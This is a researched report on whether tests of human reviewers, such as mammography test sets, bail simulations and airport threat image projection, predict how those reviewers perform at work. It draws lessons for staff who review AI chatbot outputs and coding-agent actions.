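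*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance...* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes a more informative experiment, in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 cancer cases into radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When the same cases appeared in a test in which half the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed only 12%. Using the test result to predict misses at work would have underestimated them by more than half. The prevalence effect would produce such a gap, but the setting changed too, so we can't be sure that prevalence caused all of it.

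Miglioretti and colleagues also compared test results with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms. Radiologists caught 72% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the test, compared with 73% to 83% in the clinic. Because other radiologists had done most of the clinical readings, this close match is some evidence that the tests predict how groups of readers perform, but little evidence that they predict how individuals do.

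The radiologists raised fewer false alarms in these tests than the clinics had, even though the radiologists knew that cancers were unusually common in the sets. How the mammograms were selected may again explain this. The clinics had correctly passed only 47% to 62% of the healthy women in these sets, whereas the participating radiologists passed 91% in their everyday work. The sets must have contained many mammograms that clinics had flagged unnecessarily, and a fresh reader would probably pass some of those.

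A test can therefore overstate or understate the level of performance at work. An employer can't tell which from the score without knowing how the test's cases, the information supplied with them and the prevalence differ from those on the job.

### Do the best readers in the test find the most cancers?

Even if readers score higher or lower on a test than they do at work, the test could still rank them correctly. The largest body of evidence on this comes from England, where readers in the national screening programme take the PERFORMS test. Each set contains 60 difficult cases, typically about a third of them cancers, and readers get feedback as soon as they finish.

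Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography...*, compared the cancers that 536 readers missed in the test with those they missed at work over three years, and found a correlation of 0.23. The researchers could count a miss at work only if a second reader caught the cancer, so a cancer that both readers overlooked didn't count against either. In many English centres the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, which may make such shared misses more common.

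The same group's earlier comparison, from 2020, covers 452 readers and three other measures. Each reader had taken at least five test sets and been the first reader for at least 4,500 women during the three years.

| Measure | Average in the test | Average at work | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as a share of all cases | 22.9% | 0.78% | 0.18 |
| Cases recalled | 37.5% | 5.3% | 0.15 |
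| Recalls that turned out to be cancer | 73% | 16% | 0.26 |

The averages differ enormously because the test contains so many more cancers.

With a correlation of 0.18, test scores account for roughly 3% of the variation in how many cancers readers found at work (0.18 squared is about 0.03). If both measures follow bell curves, then for two readers picked at random, the one who found more cancers in the test will have the higher detection rate at work about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 452 readers, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, as these are, though the researchers describe them as strong.

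PERFORMS is also meant to identify readers who may need help, by flagging those who score far below the rest. Of the 452 readers, 56 were flagged at least once. At work, they found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. For a reader with 4,500 cases over three years, that is about three fewer cancers found.

The outliers recalled about as many women as the others, but a smaller share of their recalls were cancers (14% against 17%). The published article prints these figures as "0.14%" and "0.17%", but 0.14 and 0.17 are proportions. There were about eight cancers and 53 recalls per 1,000 women, so roughly 15% of recalls must have been cancers.

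Outliers and non-outliers overlap a great deal. A quarter of the outliers found at least 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, more than the typical non-outlier's 7.8. A bad test result is therefore a sensible reason to look more closely at someone's work, but not enough to dismiss them.

### How much of the weakness is chance?

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the test is bad, because the record at work is noisy too. A reader who reads 4,500 cases in three years finds about 35 cancers. Even if that reader's skill never changed, chance could easily make the count 29 or 41.

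We can estimate how much this matters. If *p* is the average detection rate and *N* is the number of women each reader screens, chance alone produces a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

With *p* at 7.79 per 1,000 and *N* at 4,500, the corresponding standard deviation is 1.31 cancers per 1,000. The standard deviation among the English readers was 1.55. Chance would thus account for 1.31² / 1.55², or about 71.5%, of the variance in their detection rates. Dividing the measured correlation by the square root of what remains gives an estimate of how well the test predicts a reader's long-run rate:

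0.179 / √(1 − 0.715) ≈ 0.34

The published results don't give the average number of cases per reader. The minimum was 4,500, so many readers will have had more, and their records will be less noisy. With 9,000 cases each, the corrected correlation would be only 0.22. The table applies the same calculation to all three measures.

| Measure | Measured correlation | Variance at work due to chance, 4,500 cases | Corrected correlation, 4,500 cases | Corrected correlation, 9,000 cases |
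|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0.18 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Cases recalled | 0.15 | 4% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Recalls that were cancer | 0.26 | 23% | 0.30 | 0.28 |

These corrections are ours, not part of the English research. We assumed that every reader had the same number of cases and screened women who were equally likely to have cancer. Some readers probably serve older or higher-risk populations, so we will have counted some differences between populations as differences between readers. We didn't correct for noise in the test scores, because an employer has to make decisions with the scores it has.

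Even a correlation of 0.34 would account for only about 11% of the variation in readers' long-run detection rates. Of two readers, the one with the higher test score would have the higher detection rate about 61% of the time. That would help an employer who has many people to choose from and little other information, but the prediction for any one person could easily be wrong.

The correlation may also be low because all the readers were qualified and had plenty of practice, so the task was to distinguish between people who were already fairly good. Another possible reason is that the programme notifies outliers and may offer them training. If that helps, they will do better at work than their test results predicted.

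The correlation of 0.15 for recalls is more worrying. Recalls are common enough that chance has little effect on the work record, so chance can't explain why the correlation is so low. Noise in the test may explain part of it. But how readily a reader recalls women in the test seems to be a very poor predictor of how readily they do so at work. The researchers think this is because readers know that a recall in the test has no consequences for a patient.

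Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, scored 447 readers on a test by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well someone separates cancers from healthy cases regardless of how readily they flag. Test AUC had a correlation of 0.19 with the cancer detection rate at work and −0.06 with the recall rate. This fits the distinction between sensitivity and response criterion. An employer may therefore learn a little from a test about who can spot faults, but almost nothing about who will flag too much or too little.

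### Why smaller studies look more encouraging

Several smaller studies report higher correlations than the English ones. *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 radiologists' results on 60 test cases with two years of clinical records. The correlations for several measures of cancer detection were between 0.44 and 0.57. There was no significant relationship for specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly passes.

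With only 20 people, however, a correlation has to be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant. An estimate of 0.2 wouldn't be significant even if it were exactly right, so the significant correlations from studies this small tend to be overestimates.

The measures on which tests predict performance at work also vary from study to study. *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 1999) reported an early analysis of 27 mammogram readers, which found no evidence that accuracy in a test was related to accuracy in the clinic. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, the version that Rutter and Taplin later published reported a correlation of 0.41 between test and clinic for specificity, but still no evidence of a correlation for hit rates. This pattern is nearly the reverse of what the 2015 study found.

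The largest American comparison is closer to the English results. Miglioretti and colleagues randomly assigned 83 radiologists to one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them took a fifth set about two years later. Across all five sets, the correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.15 for hit rate and 0.14 for specificity, neither significantly different from zero. The radiologists with enough cancer cases to be included in the hit-rate comparison had seen an average of only 26 at work, so luck must have affected their records even more than it did in England.

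The choice of test cases seemed to matter. Each set had either 15 or 30 cancers, and experts had rated how hard each cancer was to see. The correlation between hit rates in the test and at work was 0.46 for the two sets with 15 cancers and a high share of subtle ones, and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that obvious cancers can't separate good readers from average ones, because nearly everyone finds them. They have no clear explanation for why sets with fewer cancers would predict better.

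This result is promising, but the researchers compared many combinations of tests and measures, and the 0.46 comes from just 36 sets of results, with a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.69. In another difficult test set, which had 30 cancers, the correlation was −0.51 among the 15 radiologists with usable records, meaning that those who scored better on the test tended to do worse in the clinic. This is probably due to chance, which can shift a correlation a long way in groups this small.

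Test results might also predict how much people improve. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after the year of their first test. Readers with higher hit rates in the test tended to increase their detection rates more afterwards (correlation 0.69). Those who raised fewer false alarms in the test tended to improve less (−0.53), and AUC had no detectable relationship with improvement.

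This pattern suggests that the test picked out readers who were more willing to flag cases, rather than readers who were better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The pattern also needs to be confirmed in another group. We estimate that luck alone would typically change a reader's detection rate by about 12 cancers per 10,000 cases, roughly twice the rise in the group's median. The readers who improved had also started from a lower rate, and unusually low rates tend to rise even without any real improvement.

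### Judges in a simulation and in court

None of these mammography studies tested whether a change that helps people in a test also helps them at work. An old study of judges comes closer to testing this, because it examined what influenced the same people's decisions in both settings.

In *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) gave 18 San Diego judges eight realistic robbery cases each and asked how much bail they would set. Each case described the accused person's ties to the area, any criminal record, and the amounts that the district attorney and the defence attorney recommended. The researchers varied these four factors separately to measure the effect of each.

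Local ties had the largest effect. The judges set bail about $1,100 higher for a newcomer with no job than for an employed resident with family nearby, which is sensible because someone with few ties has less reason to stay for the trial. A criminal record and a higher request from the district attorney also raised bail, but the defence attorney's recommendation had no significant effect.

Observers then watched five of the same judges in 106 real hearings. In court, the district attorney's recommendation almost entirely determined the bail. The defence attorney's recommendation also had some influence, unlike in the simulation. Local ties and criminal record did not help predict the bail once the researchers accounted for the two attorneys' recommendations.

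The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differed. Every simulated case was a robbery, while the real charges ranged from drug possession to murder, and attorneys based their recommendations mostly on how serious the crime was. Facts that the researchers varied separately in the simulation also tended to occur together in court. But local ties still made no separate difference when the researchers excluded the four murder cases, and they had no clear overall effect on the attorneys' recommendations.

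Ebbesen and Konecni suspected that the judges in the simulation wanted to look unbiased because they knew a student was studying their decisions. Real hearings were also brief, and following the district attorney saves time. Dhami, in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, later found a similar habit in two other courts. A model in which judges weighed all the relevant facts predicted their bail decisions less well than a simple rule based on what the police, the prosecution and earlier judges had decided.

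People may not realise that they decide this way. In a later review, *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985) concluded that decision makers in the legal system are often wrong about which policies guide their decisions. Asking the judges to explain their decisions might therefore have produced the same reassuring result as the simulation.

A judge who can reject a recommendation is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI's advice. In a study, reviewers might carefully weigh the evidence behind each recommendation because they know researchers are watching. If they mostly follow the recommendation at work, an interface that presents the evidence more clearly could improve their decisions in the study but change little on the job.

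### Laboratory effects across psychology

Psychologists have compared published laboratory and field studies of the same question to see how often effects found in a laboratory also appear outside it. The two kinds of study mostly involve different people, so these comparisons can't show whether any individual behaves the same way in both settings, but they cover far more topics than bail and mammograms.

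Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared laboratory and field effects on 38 topics, including aggression, leadership and memory. They found considerable agreement and concluded that psychological laboratories had generally produced truths rather than trivialities.

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The results from this larger sample were more mixed. Laboratory results from industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, predicted field results most reliably. Effects from social psychology were the most likely to change direction, for example by increasing a behaviour in the laboratory but reducing it in the field.

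The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, suggests that this is partly because social psychologists report more small effects. A slight shift can reverse the direction of a small effect. The magazine also cautions that work psychology's good overall record doesn't guarantee that any particular effect will have the same size, or even direction, in a real workplace.

Reviewing AI outputs is a kind of work, so the findings from work psychology are encouraging. But in that field, laboratory studies of performance evaluation carried over less well than studies of other topics, according to The Psychologist. Judging employees is arguably closer to reviewing AI outputs than most of what work psychologists study. If a company finds in a test that highlighting suspicious sentences raises the hit rate by eight points, it has fairly good reason to expect some improvement at work.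 If the gain were only one point, it would have much less reason to expect any improvement.

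## What do records and trials from workplaces show about people reviewing AI?

Workplace evidence on people who review AI is patchy, and much of it comes from jobs in which the AI gives a score or a recommendation instead of writing text. Child-welfare workers, judges and recruiters have all departed from an AI's advice fairly often, so the evidence doesn't support the simplest warning from laboratory studies, that people accept whatever a machine tells them. It is harder to tell whether departing from the advice improved their decisions, because workplace records seldom include the right answer.

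### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong risk scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault that would have been unethical to create on purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

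The fault made the tool read some facts about families as zero. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores workers should have seen and compare them with what the workers did.

| Type of call | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
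| All calls displayed as requiring investigation | 66% |
| Calls displayed as requiring investigation by mistake | 57% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate when a mid-range score was too low. For calls that should have required investigation, the displayed score made almost no difference, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Social workers who then visited the families tended to agree with the hotline workers. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11–15, they accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the rest.

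Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of these calls only in the highest band, and they still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as requiring investigation. Some of this may be automation bias. But workers would have investigated many of these calls without any score, because the county investigated about 45% of all calls and a call wrongly scored 18 might have deserved a 16.

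The workers could judge a call correctly without realising that its score was wrong. They had information from the caller and could look up the family's history in the county's database, which correctly showed the facts that the tool was reading as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. By contrast, someone reviewing a chatbot's outputs usually sees only the conversation.

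Laboratory results would lead us to expect more deference than these workers showed. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. But no laboratory study seems to have tested these workers, or people like them, on similar calls with wrong scores, so the difference could come from their training, the database or the stakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect people would treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse.

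They also cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A single hit rate from a test would hide such differences between types of error.

### Judges and recruiters who overrode the advice

Departing from an AI's advice helps only if the person's judgment is better. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received predictions of reoffending when sentencing people for serious crimes. The judges changed their sentences in response, but also systematically departed from the recommendations. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

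Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern suggests that the judges had aims besides the one the tool served, so they were not necessarily reviewing it badly. A judge who gives a high-risk defendant a short sentence may have misjudged the risk, or may have accepted it for a reason the score leaves out, and the sentencing record would look the same either way. There seems to be no matching laboratory study of this tool, although the San Diego bail study gives some reason to doubt that judges would behave in one as they do in court.

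An AI's advice can also change who gets blamed for a mistake, which matters much more at work than in an experiment. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear if a defendant reoffends after they followed the algorithm. If that is right, a laboratory study in which nobody gets blamed could underestimate how often people at work follow advice that protects them from blame.

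Recruiters seem to have made the opposite mistake in an experiment at an organisation that hires teachers. When GPT-4 screened applicants alone, hiring success rose by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 26%. When GPT-4 only advised the recruiters, they often overrode it and hiring outcomes didn't improve.

The closest experiment with recruited participants tested the opposite concern, that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that a very good AI could therefore produce worse results with a person than a mediocre one would. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters recommendations of varying quality. A company that designed its oversight only around inattention might have been unprepared for evaluators who ignored good advice.

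### Software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, is the clearest case of a laboratory gain that mostly did not appear in clinical practice. US regulators approved it in 1998, and radiologists came to use it for almost three quarters of the country's screening mammograms.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a laboratory test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the software. In 31 of the cases, the woman had an interval cancer, one that appeared between a clear scan and her next screening. We calculated the last row using the simple formula for d′.

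| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Healthy women recalled | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The software hardly improved the radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. It mostly made them more willing to recall women, and all 19 recalled more women with it than without it. A hospital that looked only at the first row would have expected the software to help its radiologists catch many more cancers.

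Clinics that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) had slightly more false alarms and no clear benefit. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. At centres that adopted it, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. The share of cancers caught didn't change.

In pooled records of 625,625 examinations from US mammography registries between 2003 and 2009, radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes read with the software and sometimes without, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. That estimate is imprecise, and nobody had randomly assigned the software, so the examinations may have differed in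 other ways. If the drop is real, one possible reason is that radiologists paid less attention to areas the software hadn't marked.

Radiologists' recall rates rose by seven points in the test but only half a point in the clinics, and the number of false marks may partly explain the difference. In the test, the software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. At that rate, a radiologist who screened 1,000 women would see about 2,800 marks, of which perhaps ten would be on a cancer. People who use such a tool every day probably learn to dismiss most of its marks, including some correct ones. Participants in a short test have little time to learn this, and cancers were also far more common in the test.

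The test was therefore misleading about the hit rate, but its d′ was a better guide. Someone who had calculated d′ would have predicted that the software would do little to help radiologists tell cancers from healthy cases, as the clinics later found.

### A randomised trial of newer AI in breast screening

Newer AI has done much better. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

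| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, without a significant rise in false alarms, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. We calculate that there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, which is what it was designed to test.

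Earlier experiments did not clearly predict this success. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions, although they read a different kind of scan. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. MASAI's result is compatible with that finding, because an AI that is usually right can improve the overall result even if people rarely catch its mistakes.

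MASAI tested a whole arrangement, including the software, the sorting of cases and the division of work, so it doesn't measure how well radiologists review AI either. The sorting may have helped the radiologists directly, since cancers must have been more common among the high-risk cases, which should weaken the prevalence effect. The trial didn't test this separately.

The trial also shows how much data a workplace trial of rare failures can require. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, even with that many women.

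### Real proposals in a study session

Some experiments fall between the laboratory and the workplace. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, as a field experiment. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, and used 48 real proposals from its 2024 health challenge. The 228 evaluators applied MIT Solve's own criteria to decide which proposals should go on to the next round.

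Of the 228 evaluators, only 20 were MIT Solve staff, while 52 were its reviewers or affiliates and 156 were students. They all worked in organised sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, with a 2.5-minute countdown for each proposal. About 63 people judged each proposal, compared with the usual two. These were study conditions, although the material was real and some participants were doing a version of their own job.

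Evaluators saw either no AI advice, a verdict from GPT-4, or a verdict with written reasons. Those who saw advice were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who didn't. The researchers had set the AI to reject more than half of the proposals, so the evaluators may have become stricter to match it. Without a ground truth, we can't tell whether the advice improved their decisions.

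Written reasons made no difference to how often people followed the AI when it recommended passing a proposal, or rejecting one on a factual criterion such as whether a prototype existed. When it recommended rejecting a proposal on a matter of opinion, such as general quality, people followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. This is a concern for reviewers of chatbot responses because many judgements of harm are partly matters of opinion, and a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any verdict.

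The effects were similar for people connected with MIT Solve and for students. This mildly supports using lay participants to predict an interface's effect, but it doesn't show that staff behave the same way in a session as in their normal work.

### Professionals who made good AI work worse

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a Yale trial in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as analysing an experiment or evaluating a supplier's contract. Most came from Prolific, and all had at least a year of experience. The tasks were realistic but were not part of the participants' own jobs. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, and earned $15 per task plus another $15 if experts graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

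On tasks that needed no outside tools, people working alone averaged 3.52. With AI they averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. The models' scores without human help varied much more. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7, so people improved on their answers. The best scored above 6, so people with access to them handed in work well below what the AI could have produced alone.

Merali concludes that people actively degraded the best models' output. That may be true, but the participants were using a chatbot as they liked, not checking a finished answer. Some may never have asked it for a complete answer, or may have preferred to do part of the work themselves. Participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5 on average. To measure reviewing, researchers would need to give people the AI's finished answer and record what they changed.

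Still, the result is similar to that in teacher recruitment, where human involvement seems to have removed much of the AI's benefit to the organisation. Laboratory studies of oversight concentrate on faulty outputs that people accept. As models improve, an employer also needs to know how often its reviewers spoil or reject good outputs.

### Why a high approval rate shows so little

A company can easily count how often its reviewers approve an AI's outputs. It might take a rate of 97% as a sign that the AI is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. In terms of the hit rate *h*, the false alarm rate *f* and the prevalence *p*,

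approval rate = 1 − *hp* − *f*(1 − *p*)

The company knows only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three unknowns give the same answer. In a made-up example, a programmer has to approve or reject 1,000 actions that a coding agent wants to take.

| | Good agent, careful programmer | Poor agent, careless programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 20% |
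| False alarm rate | 2% | 1% |
| Actions approved | 971 | 971 |
| Harmful actions approved | 1 | 80 |

The approval rate is 97.1% in both cases, but the careless programmer lets through 80 times as many harmful actions.

Changes in the approval rate over time are ambiguous too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also describe experienced developers who assume that an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. If approvals rise after a few months, the cause could be fatigue, improvements in the agent, or a programmer who has learned which requests are safe.

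People can often agree with an AI without deferring to it. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who never saw the AI's verdict reached the same decision 54% of the time. Those who saw it agreed 73% of the time, or 75% if it came with reasons, so seeing the verdict added about 20 points. An organisation that recorded only the 75% couldn't have told how much of the agreement was due to the AI's advice.

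Agreement also depends on what the AI tends to recommend. Evaluators who couldn't see the AI's verdict matched it 78% of the time when the AI had passed a proposal, but only 38% of the time when it had rejected one. If those rates held and the AI passed 90% of proposals instead of 42%, evaluators would agree with it 74% of the time without seeing its verdict.

MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its actual screening. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that the tool passed or rejected the clearer cases and left the others to staff. In an audit of 80 of the tool's decisions, people agreed with 70, or 88%. The audit didn't include the cases the tool was unsure about, which were probably the ones where people and AI would disagree most. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the AI had become much better or that staff had become more deferential since the experiment.

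Staff can also agree with the AI's decision but not with all its reasons. When MIT Solve's staff and the AI both rejected a proposal, staff thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong 53% of the time. In one of the ten disagreements, a second look showed that the AI had been right, so counting every override as a caught error would have counted the original human reviewers' mistake as a success.

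### Errors that leave no record

Missed errors are an even bigger problem than ambiguous approvals. The Allegheny County records show whether social workers accepted a family for services, but only when the hotline worker had ordered an investigation. If a worker dismissed a call about a child in danger, no one made a visit that could have revealed the mistake. The county might learn of it from a later call, if it learned of it at all.

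The workers' investigations of calls whose risk the tool had underestimated were often justified, so we know they caught many of the tool's errors. We don't know how many children in danger were among the calls that both the tool and the worker judged to be low risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the score to identify errors caused by the fault, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family.

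MASAI could count many of the missed cancers because it followed the women long enough for interval cancers to appear. A harmful chatbot response that a reviewer misses may not produce comparable evidence.

### Has anyone tested the same reviewers in both settings?

No study seems to have measured the same reviewers of AI outputs both in a laboratory test and in their own work. The mammography research compared people's test scores with their clinical records, but it measured how well they read scans, not how well they checked an AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues had work records but no laboratory test results. Dell'Acqua and Merali ran experiments with professionals but had no records of how those professionals reviewed AI in their jobs.

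The comparisons above therefore involve different people, tasks and AI systems. They can show that a laboratory result failed to appear at work, as with CAD, but they can't show whether someone who does well in a test also does well on the job. MIT Solve perhaps came closest to having evidence from both, since 20 of its staff took part in the experiment and the organisation later used AI in its real screening. Comparing the two would still require independently checked answers, because agreement with the AI doesn't measure skill in either setting.

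## How can a test of reviewers be built so that it predicts performance at work?

The best model for such a test comes from airports, which put images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. At one European airport, screeners who spotted more of the fakes also caught more of the real weapons that auditors tried to smuggle past them. A company could similarly test the people who review its chatbot's responses by hiding responses whose correct ratings are already known in their ordinary queue. Such a test would probably be better at ranking reviewers than at predicting how many harmful responses they miss.

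### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the principle behind such tests in the 1940s and called it representative design. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) states that researchers may generalise only to the people and circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists accepted this rule for people but ignored it for situations, which Brunswik called a double standard. In Hammond's example, researchers ask hundreds of participants to judge one person's character, then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general.

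Some research on reviewers also tests many people on few items. The emissions study had 2,784 participants but scored only seven tables. Suppose some faults are much easier to catch than others, so the hit rates for individual faults have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average hit rate over *n* randomly chosen faults then has a standard error of at least 25/√*n* points, however many people take the test. That minimum is about nine points for seven faults and two points for 200.

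The test also needs to sample working conditions. Hammond (2005) recalls in *Thoughts Provoked by Bernard Wolf's Paper* that a student suggested this to him in 1950 and that Brunswik agreed enthusiastically. For the chatbot reviewer, it would mean testing on busy and quiet days, and early and late in a shift.

Some psychologists objected that sampling situations was impossible, or at least difficult. Hammond replied that recordings were making it easier, since researchers could replay material such as a weather forecaster's radar images. Chatbot responses are even easier to sample, because the company can show them on the screen the reviewer uses every day. Other psychologists said they did not want to generalise beyond their experiments. Hammond had no answer to that objection, but an employer who wants to predict performance at work has to generalise beyond the test.

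The company must still decide which situations to sample. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* shows that this choice may change a study's conclusions. The sample should come from the reviewers' own queue, because if an automatic filter selects the responses they see, a sample of everything the chatbot writes would contain too few harmful or borderline responses.

### Fake weapons in real baggage

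Airports call their system threat image projection. The software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed these records from July 2015 to June 2019. The records cover 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners, who knew that the system was monitoring them. About 2.9% of images contained a fake threat.

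The researchers first asked how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Some fakes are easier to see than others, so a screener can get a high score by luck. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that comes from real differences between screeners. To estimate it, the researchers randomly split each screener's results in half and correlated the two hit rates across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

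The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The formula closely matched the airport's data. In the periods when the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. For 50 fakes, *k* is 0.5, so the formula predicts a reliability of 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. For 400, *k* is 4, and the prediction is 2.8 / 3.1, or about 0.90.

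| Fake threats per screener | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.90 |

Each doubling helps less than the last, because luck already accounts for less of the variation. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

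The number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Average hit rates had risen, so screeners differed less from one another. They may have become more skilled, or learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

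A test can rank reviewers reliably and still measure each reviewer's hit rate imprecisely. If a screener catches 80 of 100 fakes, the estimated hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

### How well did the scores predict covert tests?

A reliable test could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues could check for this because the airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. They compared the results of 1,184 covert tests with the same screeners' scores on the fakes.

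Screeners caught the item in 79% of covert tests. The odds of catching it rose by about 46% for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes, after adjusting for item type, test difficulty, machine and checkpoint. (The article's text gives 48%, but its results table implies 46%.) Starting from 79%, we calculate that a screener one standard deviation above average would catch the item in about 85% of tests, and a screener one standard deviation below average in about 72%.

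This difference between groups of screeners is useful, but it doesn't allow a confident prediction about one person on one day. By our rough estimate, the correlation between a screener's score and the result of a single covert test was only about 0.15. It can't be fairly compared with the mammography correlations, which were at least as high, because a single pass or fail is much noisier than three years of clinical records. Each screener had only two or three covert tests on average.

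The scores overstated performance, since screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the auditors' items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on the fakes shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. Even the 79% depends on how well the auditors hid their items.

The evidence also comes from one airport. The scores included fakes from the six months before and after each covert test, so the study shows that the two measures are correlated, which is slightly weaker than showing that one predicts the other. *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) had earlier examined both measures while testing a mobile app for assessing screeners. According to Buser and colleagues, the two had a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

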